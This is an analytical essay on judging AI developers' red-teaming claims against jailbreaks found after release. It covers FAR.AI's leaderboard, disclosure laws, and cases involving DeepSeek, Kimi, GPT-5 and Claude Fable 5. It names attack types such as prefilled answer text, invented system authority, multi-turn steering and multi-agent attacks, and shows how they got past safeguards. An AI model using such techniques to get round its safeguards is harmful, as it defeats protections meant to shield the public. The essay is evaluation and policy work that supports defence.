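When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, random search could therefore have missed as many as about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number could be zero, and even the upper limit is far below the 6.3% for Grok and the 1.8% for Gemini. The test supports the ranking much better than it supports any claim that the top two models are secure.

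It also can't distinguish between those two. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, partly because of their cost, though they note that such attacks are especially effective against the best-defended systems. They tested ordinary chat requests, not tool use or long agentic tasks. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, although AISI's experts had taken only six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak in an earlier version of its safeguards. A fixed set of attacks is good at identifying weak models but can't rank the strongest ones.

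The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took expertise to build. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, so the true cost could be far greater. FAR.AI says that other ways of calculating the costs change the amounts but not the models' ranking.

The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so a model that confidently gave a wrong procedure could count as jailbroken. They argue that this wouldn't change the ranking, citing other research which found that jailbreaks reduce a model's ability less and less as models improve, until the loss disappears. Their argument seems likely to hold for the comparison as a whole, but it is less reassuring for any single model's result, since nobody tested whether the 63 jailbreaks of Grok would have helped a real attacker.

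FAR.AI also spent 40 hours in 2025 attacking ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, one of the developers it ranks. That work may have helped OpenAI block some of the techniques FAR.AI later used for the leaderboard. A developer that pays for outside attacks and fixes what they expose should end up with better safeguards, so this wouldn't make the ranking false. But OpenAI's models could look somewhat stronger against FAR.AI's methods than against an unfamiliar team's.

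The leaderboard covers only models that their developers host. Classifiers on an open-weight developer's own service don't protect the files that anyone can download, so a reader comparing that developer's claims with OpenAI's should check whether the tests applied to the service or the files.

### Fuller disclosure and stronger safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of their safeguard testing, and their models did best in FAR.AI's test. Investment in safety is a more plausible explanation than coincidence, although coincidence could easily produce this pattern among only four developers. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, and a company with large safety teams will have more tests to write about.

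Publishing details of red-teaming doesn't by itself make a model harder to attack. If Google published the hours, access and instructions of every tester, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be as easy to jailbreak as before. A developer could also build excellent safeguards and say almost nothing about them.

Openness can make a stronger system look weaker. OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. A developer that never invited AISI to test its model would have no such finding to report, so ranking the two companies by the number of failures they disclose would favour the one that had searched less thoroughly.

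FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets a common minimum by requiring a model to withstand known or easily discovered attacks that other developers already defend against. If a model fails, its safeguards are weaker than its competitors' against these attacks, which comparisons with the company's own earlier models would not show.

Disclosure is still useful because a shared test gives only one score for the attacks it includes. A hospital can't learn from that score whether the developer tested prompt injection through the email tool its staff will use, or whether a repaired weakness has stayed repaired. When an outside result differs from a developer's own, readers need the details of both tests to find out why.

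### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could make developers' claims easier to compare, but as enacted, all three leave developers a great deal of choice about what the public sees.

The AI Act is the most explicit about red teaming. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing and document it. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks. They must also send the office a report on each such model. The Code asks developers to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it lets them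 remove sensitive material. A regulator may therefore know which configuration a red team attacked when customers don't.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security.

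A statement that "four private firms took part in safeguard testing" might satisfy the Act's provision on outside evaluators. The Act doesn't require developers to disclose how many hours the firms spent, what access they had, which version they attacked, or which attacks narrowly failed to qualify. It also limits reports of critical safety incidents to serious events, such as a death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights. A red team's discovery of a universal jailbreak wouldn't normally count.

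The penalties depend partly on what developers have promised. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A court can check whether a company kept a commitment to "four weeks of outside testing on the final configuration", but it has nothing to check if the company said only that it "may consider" outside testing.

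Frameworks contained a lot of the second kind of language in 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

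Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which the study associates with open-ended red teaming. They tended to commit to testing for risks in categories they had already chosen, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

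These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgement, and a standard taken from nuclear power may be too demanding for a young field. But SB 53 lets the state enforce written commitments, so vague ones limit the law's effect even on a company that behaves well.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version announced then resembles California's law. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Faster reporting would help a regulator respond to incidents, but it wouldn't help a reader compare two clean results, because clean results aren't reported as incidents.

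A law could make red-teaming claims comparable without forcing developers to publish their attacks. It could require them to state the configuration tested, the testers' hours and access, the success criterion, and the number of findings before and after repairs. Anthropic published several of these details for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI published others for GPT-5.6, apparently without giving attackers anything they could use.

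## Sorting jailbreaks found after release

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it reported that more than 400 external testers had spent over 5,000 hours on red teaming. Within a day, at least three groups said they had jailbroken the model, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. Someone would have to compare the jailbreaks with what the testers were looking for before concluding that the 5,000 hours were wasted or that the jailbreaks were trivial.

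### Would it have counted before launch?

One way to sort a jailbreak found after release is to ask whether the developer would have recorded it as a finding if one of its own testers had submitted it the day before launch. If so, the jailbreak is a counterexample to the developer's claim, and the next step is to ask why it still worked at release. If not, the claim may be accurate, and the jailbreak shows something it didn't cover. Sometimes the developer has published too little for outsiders to decide.

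The launch-day version of the release document is the best basis for judging whether a red-teaming claim covered a jailbreak, because the developer might describe the claim's scope more narrowly after an embarrassing post.

Most jailbreaks found after release have one of seven explanations. To illustrate them, suppose the developer of the no-spoilers model reports that its testers typed English questions into the finished chat product for 100 hours and never got a murderer's name.

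| Explanation | Later jailbreak | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Harm out of scope | A user learns who stole the diamonds in a heist film | The same trick fails to get a murderer's name |
| Route out of scope | A user gets the name by uploading a photograph of a page | The same request fails when typed |
| Below the success criterion | A user learns only that the murderer owned a boat | More tries with the same trick still produce no name |
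| Different configuration | A trick works in a bookshop's app that has no classifier | The trick fails in the chat product |
| In scope but missed | A user types a new trick into the chat product and gets the name | The trick also works on the version the testers had, and nobody had reported it |
| Known and accepted | A long conversation produces the name, as the developer had warned | The warning dates from before launch and gives a reason for releasing anyway |
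| Known and left unfixed | Last year's diary trick still works | Someone reported or posted it before launch, and the developer offered no explanation |

More than one explanation can apply to the same jailbreak. For example, a photograph uploaded to the bookshop's app differs from the test in both route and configuration, so checking every row is useful.

The last two rows differ in what the developer disclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains an example of acceptance. Two outside groups spent two weeks using prompt injections to attack ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards before release and planned more work on other risks the groups identified. A successful injection the week after release might therefore have used a weakness OpenAI already knew about. AISI's forecast that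 more testing of GPT-5.6 would find similar jailbreaks was public at launch, so a later one of that kind wouldn't contradict OpenAI's account.

These labels describe how a jailbreak relates to a claim, not how dangerous it is. An out-of-scope jailbreak can do more damage than one the testers missed.

### Was the problem scope or effort?

The most direct way to tell whether testers missed a jailbreak because of limited scope or too little effort is to repeat it while changing one thing at a time. For example, a jailbreak might use a photograph when the testers tried only typed prompts. If the same trick fails when typed, the untested image route explains its success. If it also works when typed, the testers could have found it within their scope but didn't.

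Timing gives weaker evidence. Contrary to what people expect, a jailbreak that an outsider finds quickly can suggest that the testers needed a different approach rather than more hours. Suppose testers found nothing in 1,000 hours and an outsider then found a jailbreak in one. If all 1,001 hours had been equally likely to produce that finding, the chance of it falling in the outsider's hour would have been about 0.1%. The outsider was probably doing something different, such as using another route or a better idea, so another 100 hours of the original testing might not have helped much.

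That calculation fails if many other people were also trying. If 10,000 people each attack a new model for 15 minutes, they spend 2,500 hours in total, but the one who succeeds may truthfully post that it took 15 minutes. Outsiders rarely know how many others tried and failed.

A record of when the testers found each jailbreak would help more. If they were still finding new ones every day when the campaign ended, they needed more time. If they had found nothing new for weeks and an outsider then found a jailbreak within the campaign's scope, they probably needed different people or methods.

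### Five results and their likely explanations

| Result | Would it have counted before launch? | Likely explanation | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old public jailbreak works on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Unclear, with no red-teaming claim to compare it with | Known publicly and left unfixed | Whether DeepSeek had seen it |
| Text placed in the answer unlocks Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not against Moonshot's claim, which concerned hacking ability | Route gap, if anyone cites the refusal rate for direct requests | How useful the answers were |
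| One toolkit breaks Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unclear for both developers | A known class of attack, either missed or accepted | Whether the answers were correct, and what each developer knew |
| Short conversations get petrol-bomb instructions from GPT-5 | Probably not as a serious finding | Partly a different configuration, partly accepted | Content of the answers, and the exact model in one case |
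| GPT-5 gets very low scores from the security company SPLX | Unclear | Different configuration | What counted as a failure |

### An old jailbreak that still worked

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on it through DeepSeek's API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three types of attack.

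| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | Text the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old public jailbreak | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system instructions |
| Text placed in the answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of those and the start of the answer |

A developer that had tested only direct requests could have reported a perfect refusal rate for this model. Struppek and colleagues don't cite any red-teaming claim by DeepSeek, so their result doesn't prove that one was false. It does show that a perfect score on direct requests is weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks. The researchers also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks weren't just producing confident nonsense.

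The first row is the most damaging for DeepSeek. Someone had written that jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have caught it in minutes with a regression test, so lack of testing time is a poor excuse for missing it.

However, a public post doesn't prove that DeepSeek knew. Its staff may never have looked for such posts and so missed something easy to find. Or they may have decided that a fix wasn't worthwhile because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. That argument has some merit for the downloaded files, which DeepSeek can't patch, but much less for the service FAR.AI attacked, where DeepSeek could add classifiers at any time. Without a published decision, "known publicly and left unfixed" is the fairest label.

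### A jailbreak and a claim about something else

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release the weights by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing cyber-related data from its training material and exercises. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement was a launch post and not a technical report, and that outsiders couldn't check its figures until the weights came out.

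On November 9, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, which reports another FAR.AI test. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time, the highest compliance rate they saw was 99.4%, so the average may be lower.

These results don't contradict Moonshot's claim about the model's capabilities, because FAR.AI measured only whether the model complies with requests. A model with little knowledge of hacking could comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker. Testing Moonshot's claim would require measuring how well the jailbroken model performs real hacking tasks. The data removal concerned only cyber material, so it gave no reason to expect protection against chemical and biological weapons misuse.

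The test would contradict a different claim, that Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses 99.7% of harmful requests. That figure is accurate for direct requests but badly wrong for this route. FAR.AI had already reported in May that the route worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it wasn't obscure. Moonshot can't block this route for people who run the model on their own computers, because they control the text it continues from. A red team for an open-weight model therefore has little excuse for not testing it.

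It helps to check whether an attacker needed a jailbreak at all. For example, in an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, allowed help with developing exploits. Getting that help wouldn't count as a jailbreak, because the safeguards didn't block it. They also found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

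### One set of attacks, several developers

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to go through the procedure once for each company, because each made different claims. In FAR.AI's cross-model test of July 2026, for example, the same toolkit produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI claims that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and that someone could find some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. If this is right, neither Google nor xAI could plausibly argue that nobody had thought of such attacks. But the developers could have known about a class of attack without knowing that a particular combination would work. They may never have seen the successful combinations,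 because FAR.AI found them by recombining parts automatically.

Google's public position suggests that it accepts at least some of this risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This explains how Google handles reports in general, but not why it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with weaknesses that two competitors had apparently fixed.

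In October 2025, months before FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots with redacted instructions for a chemical weapon and got only an automated reply. The essay doesn't link his jailbreak to any of FAR.AI's, and xAI could have fixed it without replying. His email makes it harder to believe that xAI was unaware of universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that xAI left the one he reported unfixed.

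### GPT-5's first day

Two of the three groups that reported jailbreaking GPT-5, the security companies Tenable and NeuralTrust, obtained instructions for a petrol bomb by gradually steering a conversation towards the subject. Tenable needed four prompts and NeuralTrust needed three.

OpenAI's red-teaming covered this kind of harm. The company had prioritised violent attack planning and recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to test it, including on deadly weapons. Their main result was that they judged gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, safer than the older model o3 in 65% of blind comparisons. A model can be safer than o3 in most comparisons and still provide a petrol-bomb recipe, so the posts don't contradict that result.

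In at least one case, the jailbroken configuration differed from the one that red teaming focused on. OpenAI's outside red teaming focused on gpt-5-thinking, while *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes NeuralTrust's attack on "gpt-5-chat", probably the faster model that OpenAI calls gpt-5-main in the card. On OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks for violent content, gpt-5-main failed 5.2% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.1%. Readers who checked these scores as well as the red-teaming chapter could have seen that the faster model was easier to break.

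OpenAI had also published a warning about this type of attack. Microsoft's red team tested gpt-5-thinking with more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations. It found that attacks tailored over several turns might occasionally succeed, but that they took a lot of effort and generally led to harms of moderate severity. A petrol-bomb recipe fits that description of the harm fairly well. Three or four prompts don't sound like a lot of effort, so the outside results are evidence against the claim about effort, at least for the model NeuralTrust attacked. They don't settle the question, because the prompt count leaves out any failed conversations before the successful one.

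SPLX, the third group, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without a safety-related system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and 57.1% with a basic one. The lower score is relevant to companies building their own products, since they could leave such instructions out, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. SPLX also graded "business alignment", which OpenAI did not name as a harm its red teams had prioritised.

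FAR.AI had found a much more serious problem. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reports that it fully bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. This finding supports the value of the red teaming more than the petrol-bomb posts undermine it. It is also evidence that the safeguards had a serious gap late in development.

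### Screenshots, fallback models and missing failures

Tenable supported its claim with screenshots. A screenshot can show that a model wrote something alarming, but not that the instructions it gave would work. Checking those instructions takes an expert, and on the most dangerous subjects, the person who found the jailbreak shouldn't post enough detail for strangers to check them. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or custom instructions that changed the model's behaviour. Tenable ended its post by recommending one of its own products, which is a reason to look for confirmation but not to dismiss the result.

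The model named on the screen may not be the one that wrote the answer. In ChatGPT, a router chose between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models, and a smaller mini version handled requests after a user reached the usage limit. Anthropic's classifiers send flagged Fable requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Someone could therefore post a harmful answer as a jailbreak of the new model when an older or weaker one wrote it. That answer would be evidence about a different configuration. People who find jailbreaks can avoid this mistake by recording which model produced each response.

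Public posts about jailbreaks are a skewed sample. People rarely post failed attempts, which makes models look easier to break than they are. But the worst jailbreaks may also be missing, because a responsible researcher who finds a way to get biological-weapons instructions shouldn't post it. The jailbreaks people do post will tend to be dramatic but not too dangerous to publish, such as one that produces a petrol-bomb recipe.

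### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Many researchers who want to report a jailbreak privately have no good way to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described these channels in August 2026:

| Developer and subject | Channel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open disclosure programme | No payment, and researchers must agree the timing of publication |
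| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted, and can't disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent |
| OpenAI, weapons-related jailbreaks | Bug bounty | Researchers must be accepted, and a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms in the product | No place to explain the method, and no promise of a response |
| xAI | Email address | Only an automated reply in the case they describe |
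| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | No alternative described |

Anthropic set up the first of these programmes after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may tell other affected developers about a jailbreak they report. It is unclear whether the bounty agreements allow this, so a jailbreak that works on five companies' models might be reported to only one of them.

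Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer missed a jailbreak or already knew about it. For example, if a researcher reports a weakness through a bounty in March, the developer leaves it in place, and someone else posts it in June, it will look new to outsiders. The first researcher may have agreed to keep the earlier report confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that developers have reasons to avoid a written record. Acknowledging a universal jailbreak is bad publicity, and a report could help someone suing the company show negligence. The essay offers no direct evidence that a developer has ignored a report to avoid creating a record. Both writers also have interests of their own. Barton-Cooper had a report go unanswered, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and ranks them publicly. Still, Gleave has unusually good contacts, which adds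 weight to the complaint that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is and decide on their own when to fix it.

Both authors accept the strong argument for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before it is fixed, criminals can use it. They propose keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, tell the affected developers, and publish overall figures for each model, including how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends AI vulnerability reports into CERT/CC's process, though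 developers don't have to take part.

A clearinghouse could also help show whether a developer knew about a jailbreak in some cases where we can now only guess. For example, if one had received the DeepSeek jailbreak when it first appeared and told the company, there would be a record that DeepSeek knew about it.

### Who chooses the scope?

Differences in scope explain much of the apparent conflict in these cases. The GPT-5 posts and the GPT-5 card are mostly compatible, and Moonshot could have reduced its model's hacking ability even though FAR.AI found the model easy to jailbreak. Critics who treat every screenshot as proof that a developer lied are often comparing a jailbreak with a claim that doesn't cover it. They may also discourage disclosure, since a company that publishes exactly what it tested gives them more to quote against it.

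But developers choose the scope and usually write the success criterion. Suppose the no-spoilers developer counts a jailbreak only if one message produces the murderer's full name, motive and weapon for all 20 novels, with no mistakes. Getting all of this right for 19 novels would not count. The developer can keep reporting that "no jailbreak met our criteria", and each new failure will fit an explanation in the table at the start of this section. That report tells customers almost nothing, because no realistic attack could contradict it.

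Sorting jailbreaks by the developer's own rules rewards whoever writes the narrowest ones, which is a serious objection to the procedure. It helps to ask what result would have proved a red-teaming claim wrong. That is hard to answer precisely for OpenAI's report on Astra, because OpenAI published the kinds of thing it measured but no cutoffs. FAR.AI's 75% threshold is easier to check, because anyone can see which jailbreaks fall short of it and argue that it is too high.

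The usual reply is that developers should set their criteria before testing begins, as medical researchers do when they register the main outcome of a trial. A developer that has committed to a rule can't tighten it after seeing an awkward result. Outsiders can also apply the rule to later jailbreaks themselves, instead of taking the developer's word for what would have counted.

Publishing a full grading rule in advance could be dangerous in biology, because the rule might reveal which steps matter most. A developer could instead give the full rule to AISI or another trusted body before testing and publish a summary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public version to be detailed enough for an expert to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies. That may be possible for cyberattacks but harder for some weapons.

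Fixing the criteria early stops a developer from changing them later, but they may still be poorly chosen. The no-spoilers developer could announce its 20-novel rule a year ahead and still learn nothing useful. Outsiders therefore need a say in whether the rule matches the harm it is supposed to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the developer would publish how often this happened. Counts of near misses would also help, because a jailbreak that works on 19 of 20 novels is very different from one that works on none.

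Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a criterion, as Anthropic did when it decided to let all users look for flaws in source code. In the first release after such a change, a developer could grade its findings under both the old and new criteria. Readers would then know how much of any improvement came from better safeguards and how much from the change in criteria.

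## A worked case: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and took it offline that Friday night. Over those days, a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots, Amazon's researchers reported a way round the safeguards, and the US government restricted who could use the model. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) treated the matter as settled because the model was supposed to be unable to help with cyberattacks and someone had got past that restriction within days. Whether this made Anthropic's red-teaming claim false depends on what the company claimed at launch.

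### What Anthropic claimed on June 9

In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Fable's classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same with suspected attempts to copy Fable by training on its answers. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software.

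The red-teaming claim is about cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote that an outside bug bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It added that outside organisations had not yet found one for long agentic tasks, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The post has no similar figure for biology or chemistry.

Anthropic describes these tests in much more detail in the system card. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and a task-specific jailbreak as one that unlocks a particular task. Anthropic revised the card on June 11 and June 25 but listed no changes to the results below.

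| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of agentic tasks |
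| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably the same Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | The Opus 4.8 variant | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
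| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours come from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. But each model needs its own probe, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems weren't identical. The launch post also gives a slightly higher figure than the card, where Anthropic estimates the effort as "on the order of 1,000 hours".

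The private bounty did use Fable 5. If its 2,000 submissions took as long as the average public attempt, about 36 seconds, they add up to only 20 hours. By the rule of three, the upper limit would then be 150 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, compared with 3 for the public bounty. Submissions may well have taken longer than attempts, so 20 hours could be far too low, but Anthropic doesn't give the true figure. It says that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

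In the tests on Opus 4.8, Trajectory Labs also found a way to make the model exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite the Fable-style safeguards. Anthropic left this result out of the launch post, which says the company had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system" on more complex and realistic tasks. The exploit doesn't contradict that statement, because Trajectory Labs wasn't attacking the production system. But if 1,000 hours of testing on Opus 4.8 count as evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, the exploit does too.

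AISI had the right configuration, and within a few hours its red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single offensive questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably to the end. AISI was still working on the jailbreak at launch, and warned that these times didn't measure how robust the safeguards were compared with other models'.

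The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none produced an answer. Together with AISI's result, this suggests that Fable 5 was well protected against known jailbreaks but less so against new ones devised by experts. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards met that expectation for complete agentic tasks but not for single questions.

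### From launch to shutdown and back

*Axios* and *Fortune* have published the most detailed accounts of that week. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and Anthropic's posts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
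| Soon afterwards | A hacker called Pliny the Liberator announces a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials what its researchers found |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control directive from the Commerce Department |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
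| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, wherever they lived. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it didn't order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

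Accounts of the hours before the directive differ. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to The Next Web (2026), he added, "Dario refused." An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a national security threat. These accounts are compatible if officials did not describe Fable that way in the morning's talks, but nobody has published a record of those talks.

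### Sorting Pliny's jailbreak

Pliny's and Amazon's findings have little in common, but they are easily confused. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) attributes the directive to Pliny's post, while Anthropic, Axios, and Herrera and Nolan all trace it to Amazon's report.

Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the screenshots and Anthropic's reply.

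The harms were only partly in scope. The 1,000 hours covered cyber tasks, and the launch post describes no classifier for psychological manipulation. The method of attack was in scope, because Anthropic's card counts attacks by several cooperating agents as jailbreaks.

The configuration is in doubt because Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 could explain this, but SecurityWeek's report doesn't identify the other model. Fable notifies users when a fallback happens, so complete transcripts might show whether one did.

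Anthropic said that the answers Fable 5 did write contained only general information from public sources. By its criterion, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had gotten past the model's refusals, but the classifiers were still working.

If Anthropic's account is right, Pliny's finding wouldn't contradict the launch claim, because it fell below the success criterion and partly involved a different configuration. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek reports no independent check of the answers. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, although such a review might not catch a bypass that the company's monitoring missed.

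Anthropic went too far in denying that this was a jailbreak. It lists safety training among Fable's safeguards, so a trick that defeats the training is a jailbreak of that layer. Pliny also published what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt. In its July guide to the safeguards, Anthropic says it doesn't try to prevent such leaks and publishes the prompts itself.

### Sorting Amazon's finding

Amazon's report isn't public, but Anthropic shared it privately with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, gives the best description of it. She writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. When they asked for a security review, Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code and,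 in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

In its post on the model's return, Anthropic gives a similar account but adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be the same material described differently. To prove that a patch works, a defender often needs a script that triggers the flaw in the unpatched code, and an attacker could start from the same script.

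Amazon's researchers tested the model that Anthropic had just released, so a difference in configuration doesn't explain their finding. They used ordinary typed requests, which were also in scope.

The harm is harder to classify, partly because Anthropic explained its rules more fully after the event. In the July guide, it classes fixing simple flaws as benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic wants to allow much of it. Exploit development is high-risk, and the classifiers should block it. At launch, Anthropic had said only that the blocks covered potentially harmful offensive uses, including those that could also serve defenders. By that broader description, and since Fable 5 refused the plain request, Amazon's researchers did get help that the safeguards were meant to block.

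Amazon's finding wouldn't have counted as a universal jailbreak before launch, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that asking for fixes also unlocks ransomware or network intrusion. It might well have counted as a task-specific jailbreak. Both successes in the public bounty involved simple tasks with defensive uses, and both relied on tailored rewording or extra software around the model. Amazon's finding looks similar, except for the exploit demonstration, which could be more serious.

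### How dangerous was it?

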